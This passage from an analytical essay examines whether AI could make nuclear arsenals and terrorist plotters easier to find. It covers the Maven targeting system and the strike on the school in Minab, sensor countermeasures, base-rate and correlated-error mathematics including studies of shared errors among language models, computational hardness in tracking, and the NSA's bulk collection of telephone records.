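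In the 80,000 Hours interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that a state could use the operation's method to smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory, and so retaliate even against perfect missile defence. An attacker would then have to search its own ports and roads as well as the enemy's.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first large test of AI-assisted targeting by the US military. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also suggested which unit should strike a target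 and with what weapon.

According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Anthropic's model Claude was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

One of that day's targets was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people there, at least 123 of them children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military base, but a fence went up between them some time between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) found that satellite images also showed that the watchtowers were gone and that the site had three public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a marked-out sports field.

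Accounts of the cause differ, and most rely on unnamed officials. People briefed on the preliminary findings told the New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the claim in its title to its sources, and reports that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared new images with old ones. It also says it was unclear whether anyone had requested that comparison.

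The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had recorded changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note because the military's systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true, since a general warning that a file is old is different from a note that the building is now a school.

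The accounts that give AI a larger role rely on a Bloomberg investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. A French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, identifies the AI system as Maven. Palantir denies responsibility, saying there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026).

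The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress asked for them in July, but Newsweek found that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. CNN's sources said in a report carried by Egypt Independent that the full review of intelligence that normally follows such a strike had not begun by early July.

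A false label entered the system and Maven made it much quicker to act on, but software did not invent the target in any of these accounts. If 99% of a day's 1,000 targets were correct, ten would still be wrong, and staff would need 1,000 hours to spend an hour checking each target. AI could have done that checking by comparing recent images of every target with old ones and flagging a building with a new sports field. Like the downing of Flight 655, then, the strike on Minab seems to have been a failure that better use of machines could have prevented.

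Recognising camouflaged targets may be harder. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon figures in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Newer versions may well do better, but a Ukrainian drone developer told the paper in 2026 that automatic targeting still caught fewer than half of targets, because the rest were camouflaged.

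### The case that nuclear arsenals are becoming easier to find

These cases matter for the counterforce scenario, in which a state uses its lead in AI to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that doing this was becoming easier even without a large lead in AI. States protect their weapons mainly by hardening them (such as in concrete silos), hiding them, or having many of them. Improved accuracy has made hardening less effective. By their estimate, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now.

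Lieber and Press think sensors are making concealment less effective. They accept that the 1991 hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers went badly, but note that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process what they collect much faster. They also have a precedent at sea, where the US Navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War.

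Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, describes drones that can circle for long periods outside a country's airspace and ground sensors near a base that can detect the vibration, sound or radiation of a passing vehicle. Press stresses continuous observation. A pilot in 1991 had to find a launcher again after it had driven away, whereas a system that follows the launcher from its garrison never has to search those 78 square miles. Press expects AI to help by picking out faint patterns in this data.

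*The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) also warns that new sensors and data analysis may expose both mobile missiles and submarines, so that states could no longer be sure of retaliating. According to AI Frontiers, radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's surface wake, and satellites with lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) might detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to 200 metres.

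### Decoys, netting and seawater

In a November 2025 interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that it is very hard to find anything in the sea. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the sea distorts it, and modern submarines are quieter than the background noise, which is increasing as shipping grows. Submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick's estimate that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

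In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas made the narrower objection that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking that American submarines were becoming vulnerable. The Soviet precedent doesn't provide one, because Soviet submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy adds that even then the United States could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal.

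On land, defenders have cheap countermeasures, and Lalwani mentions netting over roads, decoy launchers and driving at night or under cloud. In a crisis, a state could also attack the satellites. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together, so a method that works against today's launchers may not work for long.

| Method | What it detects | Main difficulty | What a defender can do |
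|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater microphones | The sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller | Quiet submarines and a noisy sea | Play recordings of submarines from decoys |
| Radar satellites over the sea | The surface wake of a moving submarine | Wakes are visible only in some conditions | Go slower or deeper |
| Lidar satellites | The submarine itself, down to about 200 metres | They need clear weather | Stay deeper or under cloud |
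| Underwater drones | A submarine they can follow at close range | Low endurance, poor communications and the number needed | Remove or sabotage those in home waters |
| Radar satellites over land | Launchers on roads | Telling launchers from decoys and other lorries | Use netting, decoys and short journeys |
| Sensors on the ground near bases | Vibration, sound or radiation from passing vehicles | Placing them in enemy territory | Search for them, or send heavy decoys past them |

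An attacker could combine detection methods, so no single one has to work everywhere. A satellite could detect a submarine once and an underwater drone could then follow it, roughly as AI Frontiers proposes. Winter-Levy grants that AI might combine many weak readings in this way, but thinks an attacker would need enormous numbers of drones to cover even part of the ocean. Cheap AI-designed drones would weaken that objection but not eliminate it, because an attacker would still have to put many of them in waters the defender patrols.

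The best historical evidence on both sides is old. Iraq hid its launchers before cheap drones and modern image recognition existed, and the US Navy succeeded against Soviet submarines before submarines became as quiet as they are now. Mobile launchers now seem more exposed than submarines, because they give off many signals that existing sensors can record. The United States probably already has more images and intercepts of them than its analysts can read, and AI is good at solving that kind of problem.

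### Why finding 95% may not be enough

If a rival had 300 weapons and an AI could find and destroy 95% of them, about 15 would survive. In a summary of the interview that also uses the 95% figure, Rodriguez concludes that the stakes would hardly change, because the surviving weapons could still devastate the attacker's cities. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

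A target can survive an attack even when its location is known. Press estimates that two Minuteman III warheads aimed at the same Russian silo had about a 79% chance of destroying it in 1985 and have about a 96% chance today. In an attack on 200 silos, that would reduce the number of surviving silos from about 42 to eight. Press thinks better accuracy has also made it practical to aim a third warhead at each silo, which would leave one or two silos if the warheads failed independently.

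But failures often have a common cause. If a new kind of netting hides launchers from the attacker's sensors, every launcher under it may survive. An attacker who knows only that a system finds 95% of weapons on average can't tell whether it misses one in 20 every time or finds all of them on most days and loses track of the whole force on others.

The attacker also can't measure the 95% directly. It can test its system on its own launchers or on simulated ones, but it can't rehearse by attacking the rival's real submarines. A system that misses 1% of weapons has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a miss, so an attacker would need about 300 realistic trials, all successful, to be fairly confident that its system misses less than 1%.

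Some strategists would still want a 95% system. Winter-Levy describes a long-running disagreement between academics, most of whom think any substantial retaliation makes a first strike pointless, and supporters of "damage limitation", who see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20. American policy has long followed the second view. A government that held this view might use a 95% system in a war it already expected to become nuclear, if it thought it was likely to lose cities by waiting too. I find it much harder to imagine a leader starting a nuclear war in peacetime based on an untested estimate.

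### How AI helps those who hide

Much depends on whether AI improves searching faster than it improves hiding. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may make deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises this as AI acting as a "fog of war machine". An AI could plan the movements of real and fake launchers so that they looked alike, or produce false radio traffic far more convincing than Japan's in 1941. Winter-Levy suggests that a state could also alter its missile tests when it knew rivals were watching, so that their AI learned the wrong patterns.

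Defenders also know where their own launchers are, so they can run a good AI on satellite images of their bases and correct whatever gave the launchers away. Attackers seldom get such clear feedback, because a decoy that fools them never appears in their records as a mistake.

But decoys become more expensive as sensors multiply. In 1991, a decoy had to fool a pilot flying past. To fool a modern sensor network, it might also need the right weight, heat and radio signals, and it would have to leave a garrison at a believable time. A decoy that does all this is not much cheaper than a real launcher. A defender whose AI is weaker than the attacker's might not know which detail gave the decoy away.

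The seeker may also improve without anybody noticing. Winter-Levy points out that a rival could see thousands of new satellites or underwater drones and respond to them, but might not learn that the attacker was using better software to interpret data it already had. The Soviet navy was apparently slow to adapt to American tracking, and a sudden advance in AI could leave a rival similarly slow to respond.

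On land, AI seems likely to help seekers more than hiders, because a launcher that leaves its garrison while a satellite is overhead probably gives the AI a lot to analyse. At sea, AI seems likely to help hiders more, at least until someone installs sensors throughout the oceans, because a quiet submarine in the middle of the Pacific may leave nothing to analyse.

Governments may react before anyone knows who is ahead. Press notes that even people who doubt AI's value for searching concede that it will make states less confident in their own arsenals. Winter-Levy and Lalvani (2025) warn in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* that a state fearing AI attacks on its command systems may cut steps from its process for launching a counterattack. Officers would then have less time to recognize a false warning, much as Rogers had too little time to find out that Flight 655 was climbing.

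## The mathematics of combining evidence

Mathematicians have proved several limits on how reliable a conclusion can be when it combines weak evidence, such as faint traces of a submarine or small facts about a person. These limits apply to a superintelligence as much as to a junior analyst, but each holds only under certain conditions, which people often leave out when they cite the limits in arguments about surveillance or AI.

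### Looking for 3,000 people among 300 million

Suppose that 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are planning attacks, the same numbers that Sam Savage's book chapter *Probability and the War on Terror* assumes for the United States. A program reads everyone's records and flags suspects with a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 2,970 of the plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are plotters, is about 1%.

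Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in response to evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend. Before the search, the odds that any given person is a plotter are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the recall divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, so the odds rise to about 1 to 101.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) rearranges the formula to find how good a test must be. For at least half the flags to be correct, the likelihood ratio must be at least as large as the odds against an average person being a plotter. This holds whether a neural network or a human judge does the flagging. In this example the ratio would have to be at least 99,999, about a hundred times what the program achieves. Pollanen estimates that the tools American courts use to predict violent re-offending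 have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. In this example, a test with a ratio of 6 would flag nearly 17,000 innocent people for every plotter it flagged.

The imaginary program is far better than any tool of this kind that Pollanen examined, but it still wrongly flags 101 people for each plotter it finds. That is almost exactly the ratio Bostrom thought the public might accept after losing a few great cities. There is a little evidence that people tolerate false alarms. An experiment in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) found surprisingly high acceptance of them, though a false alarm on a journey usually does much less harm than a prison sentence.

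*Data Mining for Terrorists*, a 2006 essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier, is the best-known version of this argument. Schneier explained that banks can search for card fraud because thieves use about 1% of cards each year, many thieves buy similar things, and a false alarm takes one phone call to resolve. Terrorist plots, by contrast, are very rare and differ from one another, and each false alarm takes up investigators' time. Schneier imagined a system that checked a trillion events a year for ten plots and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless events, which would give the police 27 million leads to follow every day.

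### A second look

Schneier's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006) included a similar calculation and the conclusion that finding terrorists through mass surveillance is "logically impossible". But the calculation assumes that the search stops after one test. An anonymous reader of Schneier's earlier essay pointed out that doctors look for rare diseases by screening everybody with a cheap test, then using a more careful one on the much smaller group that tested positive.

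Suppose a second program examines only the people the first one flagged, with the same error rates, and that its errors are independent, meaning that it is no more likely to make a mistake about somebody because the first program did. The second program keeps 2,940 of the 2,970 plotters and wrongly flags only about 300 of the 300,000 innocent people. Precision rises from 1% to about 91%. The second flag multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a plotter, which were 1 to 101, by another 990. A third independent test would probably leave no innocent people.

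Each extra test also misses some plotters. After two tests, the search has missed 60 of the 3,000, and after three, about 90. That hardly matters to a police force trying to stop most attacks, but it would defeat the strictest form of the panopticon, which must catch every plotter because a single one could kill billions.

In 2006 the second look required people. If a detective spent one working day on each of the 300,000 suspects, the job would take 1,250 detectives about a year. An AI could read the same files overnight, and it can use evidence that previously needed a human viewer. Schneier (2026) notes in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* that people can now ask an AI questions about video footage in plain language. This removes much of the practical force of the 2006 argument, which relied heavily on the work needed to check false alarms.

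The same arithmetic applies at sea. The oceans cover about 3.6 million squares measuring 10 km by 10 km. If five of those squares contained submarines, a satellite system with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 3,600 empty squares on every pass, along with those five. An attacker could send a drone to check each flagged square, but that is much more expensive than rereading a file, and the submarines would be moving in the meantime.

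### Two tests that make the same mistake

The weak assumption in the two-step search is that the steps are independent. Savage's chapter begins with a woman who learned at Minneapolis airport in 2004 that her son, John Anderson, who was in a baby carriage, was a suspected terrorist. Checking his name against a second list copied from the first would have flagged him again, but looking into the carriage was enough to clear him.

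A novelist researching a bombing may read and buy much the same things as a bomber. Ten programs that all analyze the novelist's browsing history are likely to make the same mistake, so calling the publisher would help more than adding an eleventh program.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often this happens. If two tests have false-alarm rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), the chance that both wrongly flag an innocent person is

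p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

When both rates are 0.1%, the first term is one in a million and the second is about ρ/1000, so a correlation above about 0.001 is enough to make the second term larger. For errors this rare, ρ is also roughly the chance that the second test repeats the first test's mistake.

| Correlation between the tests' errors | Innocent people flagged by both | Precision |
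|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 600 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 3,300 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 75,000 | 4% |
| 1 | 300,000 | 1% |

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models judge the same true and false claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their written answers. They also trained simple classifiers called probes to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different developers' families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These models made mistakes far more often than once in a thousand claims, so the figures may not carry over to a surveillance program. But the two-step search would need a correlation below about 0.01 to keep its precision above 50%, and nothing in these experiments suggests that two language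 models reading the same file would come close to that.

A watcher usually can't measure the correlation either, because that requires knowing who is innocent. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution. They ask two models about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share a mistake that can be detected without knowing the right answer. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the check can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. A program that consistently classifies the novelist as a bomber would therefore pass.

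### The floor under an average

Shared errors also limit how precisely many sensors can measure something. Suppose n sensors estimate a submarine's position. Each has an error with variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two errors have correlation ρ. To find the variance of the average, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) shared terms of ρσ², then divide by n²:

σ²[1/n + (n − 1)ρ/n] = σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ].

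As the number of sensors grows, the term containing n shrinks towards zero, leaving ρσ². If ρ is 0.1, the variance cannot fall below a tenth of σ², which is the variance ten sensors with independent errors would achieve. A hundred correlated sensors do as well as about nine independent ones, and a million do as well as slightly fewer than ten.

Statisticians have known for decades that dependence between sources limits the value of combining them. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called the upper limits "remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine leading language models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding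 more models of the same sort could never have raised that figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% expected for independent judges of the same quality.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single source. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The wrong models usually chose the same wrong answer, so they could outvote the right ones.

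*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a further problem, based on 67 models from 21 providers. In one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 5% or so of the questions, more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Voting can't produce a correct answer that none of the models gave, but a system that reasoned afresh from their answers could, at least if it was better than they were.

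Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. One plausible explanation is that these models no longer make careless mistakes, so most of their remaining mistakes come from evidence that would mislead anybody. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If a superintelligence were made of many copies, like Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the copies could do an enormous amount of work in parallel but would be poor at catching one another's misconceptions.

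An AI could still get below the error floor by choosing its sensors well. A cloud that hides a submarine from lidar doesn't affect an underwater microphone, so one microphone may help more than a hundred extra lidar satellites. An AI can also measure a shared error and subtract it. If a navy tracks one of its own submarines and every sensor places it two kilometres too far north, the navy can shift its readings of other submarines two kilometres south. It can't easily correct an error that occurs only with enemy submarines, such as one caused by an unfamiliar decoy.

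### Good's theorem and "too much data"

In 1967 I. J. Good, a statistician and wartime codebreaker, proved that making a free observation before choosing what to do can't lower an ideal reasoner's expected result. Officials who complain of too much data imply that they would have done better with less, but an ideal reasoner could never expect to do better by ignoring free data. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

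In the proof, a reasoner without the observation has to pick one action to cover every possible result. With the observation, the reasoner can still take that action whatever the result and do exactly as well as before, or switch when the result makes another action look better.

For example, suppose a commander thinks there is a 5% chance of an attack tonight. An attack would do 10 points of harm if the soldiers were asleep and 5 if they were awake, and waking them adds 1 point whether or not an attack comes. The expected harm is 0.5 if they sleep and 1.25 if they are woken, so the commander lets them sleep. Now suppose a free report tells the commander whether a sign has appeared that is seen on 80% of nights with an attack and 10% of other nights. If the sign appears, the chance of an attack rises to about 30%, which is high enough to justify waking the soldiers. Waking them only on those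 nights lowers the expected harm to 0.435. If the sign were too weak to justify waking anyone, the expected harm would stay at 0.5.

Good's theorem concerns averages, so a true report can still lead to a bad decision in a particular case. It holds only if the observation is free, including the time it takes to read, and making it doesn't change the facts the decision depends on. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion without such restrictions "clearly false". Wheeler answers that the supposed exceptions all contain a hidden cost of learning.

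In intelligence work both conditions often fail. One fails because reading takes time, though AI can nearly eliminate that time. The other is harder to satisfy because an enemy who knows about a wiretap can use it to mislead, as Hamas reportedly did before October 2023. A reasoner that estimates realistically how often an enemy lies can discount what it hears, but one that trusts the wiretap too much would be better off without it.

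More data can also hurt a program that follows a fixed rule. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives the example of a system that monitors 1,000 attributes, such as visits to particular places, when an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about one in 30 decillion (a decillion is 1 followed by 33 zeros). But if the system flags anyone who matches at least 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 innocent people per million. If it then monitors another 1,000 attributes of the same kind and still flags anyone with at least 15 matches, the number rises to roughly 83,000 per million.

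Pollanen overstates the case in concluding that, beyond some scale, no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure. With 2,000 attributes and a threshold of 30, the system would wrongly flag only about one innocent person in four million. How many plotters it would still find depends on whether the new attributes are related to plotting. If they aren't, an ideal reasoner would ignore them and keep applying the old rule to the old data. The failure in this case comes from a badly chosen rule rather than too much data, and a capable AI should be able to choose a better one.

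### What no analysis can add

Good's theorem puts no upper limit on what a clever reader might get out of a file. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, does. Let X be somebody's plan, Y everything the watcher has recorded, and Z any conclusion the watcher draws from Y. The mutual information between two things measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other on average. The inequality is

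I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The reason is that Z depends on the plan only through the records. Someone who already has the records learns nothing more about the plan from Z, so Z can't contain more information about the plan than the records do.

Suppose a plotter is equally likely to have chosen any of eight targets, and the records rule out four of them but fit the other four equally well. The best possible program, however intelligent, will then name the right target one time in four. Pollanen proves a simple case of this for risk scores. Courts can rescale a tool's scores so that a "30% risk" matches an actual risk of 30%, but as long as the order of the scores stays the same, the tool is no better at separating dangerous defendants from the rest.

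The inequality is consistent with records containing more than people have learned from them. The Navy's unread messages of 1941 contained a great deal about Japan's carriers that nobody in Washington could extract in time. Y also includes everything the AI knows from elsewhere, such as how earlier plots developed, and that knowledge may make an ordinary-looking purchase informative. A superintelligence could therefore learn far more than human analysts from the same files, but no more than Y contains.

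A superintelligence could also learn about conversations nobody recorded, because plans leave other traces. Plotters give nothing away only if the records look just as they would have without a plot. Someone who has made a decision and told nobody may manage this until the preparations start. Hamas could keep its leaders' discussions off phones and radios, but it couldn't assemble thousands of fighters without some of their phones moving. Sinwar's reasons for choosing the date, however, may have left no trace.

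Encryption can make a plan unreadable even to a superintelligence. The fleet code JN-25 disguised each number by adding another from a book. If the clerks had used random additions and never reused them, as in a one-time pad, the number 72079 could have stood for any five-digit number with equal probability. The message would have revealed nothing about its contents except their length.

Few people use one-time pads, because the key has to be as long as the message and both sides need a copy. Ordinary encryption uses a short key, so an intercepted message of reasonable length usually contains enough information to determine the original text, because only one key turns it into sensible language. The data processing inequality therefore offers no protection, and secrecy depends on how much computation it takes to find that key.

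### Matching observations to objects

Tracking also involves hard calculations. If a radar shows ten aircraft as ten dots, and ten dots again on its next scan, the tracker must match each new dot to an aircraft. There are 10 choices for the first aircraft, 9 for the second and so on, which makes 10! (ten factorial), or about 3.6 million, possible matchings. Every further scan multiplies the total by 10!. In general, n objects in k scans allow (n!)^(k−1) matchings.

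Ten objects seen in three radar scans can be matched across the scans in about 13 trillion ways. A computer that checked a billion matchings a second would take less than four hours to check them all, but with five scans it would take more than five billion years. Real radar also misses some objects and reports others that don't exist, which adds possibilities.

Fortunately, a computer doesn't have to check every matching. For two scans, well-known methods find the best one in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of objects. With three or more scans, the problem becomes NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also solve everything in NP. (*Machine Learning Methods for Data Association in Multi-Object Tracking*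 (2018) puts the boundary at two scans because it counts new scans added to existing tracks.)

Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. This is the P versus NP problem, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (28 November 2026) described as still unsolved. Approximation can also be hard. According to *Design, Evaluation and Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Heuristic Algorithms* (2012), no efficient method can guarantee a matching whose total weight is within any fixed multiple of the minimum, at least when the weights can take any values.

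Weighing evidence can also be computationally hard. Analysts can do it with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links possible events and gives the probability of each one given its causes. A network of 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating them is NP-hard too. Always answering "50%" guarantees an error of no more than 50 percentage points, and Dagum and Luby showed that guaranteeing a smaller error is NP-hard when the network includes evidence.

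### Why hard problems often have good solutions

If a problem is NP-hard, no efficient method can solve every case of it, assuming that P and NP differ, but the cases people meet in practice may be much easier. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways round the difficulty, including accepting an approximate answer, using randomness, and specialising in the cases that come up. One of its examples is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities and is also NP-hard. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

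Trackers use the same methods. They first discard impossible matches, such as one that would require a lorry to move 50 kilometres in a minute. Many then use a technique called Lagrangian relaxation, which *Multi-Scan Implementation of the Trajectory Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Filter* (2019) describes as widely used for tracking over several scans. The program splits the problem into easy two-scan problems and solves each separately. Where the solutions contradict each other, it adds a penalty and solves them again, repeating this until they mostly agree. *On Communication-Efficient Multisensor Track Association via Measurement Transformation* (2023) calculates that in one version the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of tracks, so doubling the tracks makes the job take about eight times as long.

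*Multi-Scan Multi-Sensor Multi-Object State Estimation* (Moratuwage, Vo and colleagues, 2022) uses random sampling instead. The program changes part of a matching at random, favours changes that fit the measurements better, and so collects many good matchings without examining the rest. It worked efficiently on simulated data, but real crowds and forests would be a harder test.

The number of possible matchings is a poor guide to how hard a tracking problem is. A thousand lorries with legible number plates have an astronomical number of possible matchings, but they can be matched immediately using a cheap camera at each end of a motorway. Two identical missile launchers that enter a tunnel and come out an hour later have only two possible matchings, but if nothing in the records distinguishes them, no amount of computing will show which is which. Someone hiding launchers would therefore do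 better to make them look alike than to try to overload the enemy's computers.

A watcher can also make data association easier by tagging its targets. Bostrom's freedom tags would identify their wearers, so the system would hardly need to work out which of a million blurred figures was the person it saw yesterday. Data association is hard mostly for watchers who can't tag their targets, such as a navy tracking another country's submarines.

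Others think complexity theory is more relevant. A reader's comment on *Complexity no bar to AI*, a discussion of Gwern's essay, called a problem's complexity class "a decent heuristic" for how hard it will be in practice, and gave the simulation of quantum mechanics as an example. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is.* (Adams, 2026) argues that computational hardness is a better guide to what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence. Both have a point when an approximate answer is useless, as in the search for an encryption key. In delivery routing, by contrast, a nearly optimal route still saves money.

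Encryption is also the case in which people deliberately choose a hard problem. In June 2026, Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* observed that AI and other advances had brought most of the good consequences of P = NP while codes remained unbreakable. That may be changing for some codes. In early December, the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page listed reports that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Much more work is often needed before a theoretical flaw can be used to read messages, but an intercepted message protected by a hard problem could become readable years later.

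A watcher often doesn't need to break the encryption. Gwern notes that the NSA has stolen keys, planted bugs in hardware and tapped private cables, and that an encrypted message usually exists in readable form on somebody's phone. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem, since they would "merely need to be smarter than us" and have better rules of thumb.

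### Which results would bind a superintelligence

Outside encryption, NP-hardness would probably be the least important limit. It formally applies to a superintelligence, but it applies to everyone else too, and an AI with better approximations than its opponents has an advantage even if it never finds the best answer.

The floor set by shared errors is more serious because a superintelligence might not know how high it is. It could design sensors that fail for different reasons, probably better than people could, but to check that they do, it needs cases where it knows the truth. A secret police force gets such cases whenever it searches a house, but an attacker planning a first strike gets almost none, so it could be very confident in a thousand sensors that share one flaw.

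The data processing inequality applies to any analyst, however intelligent, so its practical effect depends on how much the records contain. Evidence can be counted in bits, each of which doubles the odds. Picking one person out of 8 billion takes about 33 bits, and a record of a phone being at the same address every night supplies most of them. Raising the odds that somebody is one of the 3,000 plotters from 1 in 100,000 to even takes only about 17 bits, but those bits must be about what the person intends. Most people's phones contain huge amounts of data about where they have been and much less about what they will decide to do.

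Bayes' rule also applies to every reasoner, but precision is low in the plotter example mostly because plotters are rare. In a comment on Schneier's essay, a reader named Joe Buck noted that data mining works well against an opposition party because its members are numerous and act mostly in the open. If 10% of the 300 million people opposed their government, and the original program recognised them with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it would find 29.7 million opponents and wrongly flag 270,000 other people. That is nearly as many innocent people as before, but precision is now 99%, even without a second check.

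## Mass surveillance systems in use

After September 11, the United States began collecting records on most of its population to find a few terrorists, and reviewers with access to classified files later assessed what this achieved. East Germany, China and Russia have watched their populations largely to control political opposition, which can involve millions of people. Nobody has audited those systems in the same way, so most of the evidence about them comes from archives, leaks and people the police caught.

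### American telephone records

From late 2001, the NSA collected records of nearly all calls made through certain American telephone companies. Each record included both phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not what anyone said. The agency kept the records for five years. The public learned of this in June 2013, when the Guardian published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Seven months later, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal agency whose members could read the classified files, published a review.

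NSA analysts had to start each search of the phone records from one number, the "seed", that a designated official had good reason to link to terrorism. They weren't allowed to look through the records for suspicious patterns. The software listed every number in contact with the seed, then every number in contact with those, and so on for up to three steps, or "hops". If each phone had contacted 100 others and none of the contacts overlapped, three hops would reach a million phones. Searching that far could reveal an accomplice who spoke to a suspect only through somebody harmless.

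Intelligence agencies cited 12 successes to which the telephone records had contributed. The Board sorted them by what the records had added, counting some more than once.

| What the records added | Cases, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Evidence that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| More details about suspects or plots that investigators already knew about | 7 |
| Quick leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
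| The identity of an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| News that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Disruption of a plot | 0 |

The one suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007, the NSA found an indirect link between his phone number and one in Somalia that it was tracking in connection with the militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI reopened an earlier investigation of Moalin that it had closed for lack of information, and in 2013 a jury convicted him and three others of funding the group. Nobody accused them of planning an attack. The Board thought the FBI might well have found Moalin anyway, because his number was already linked to other open investigations.

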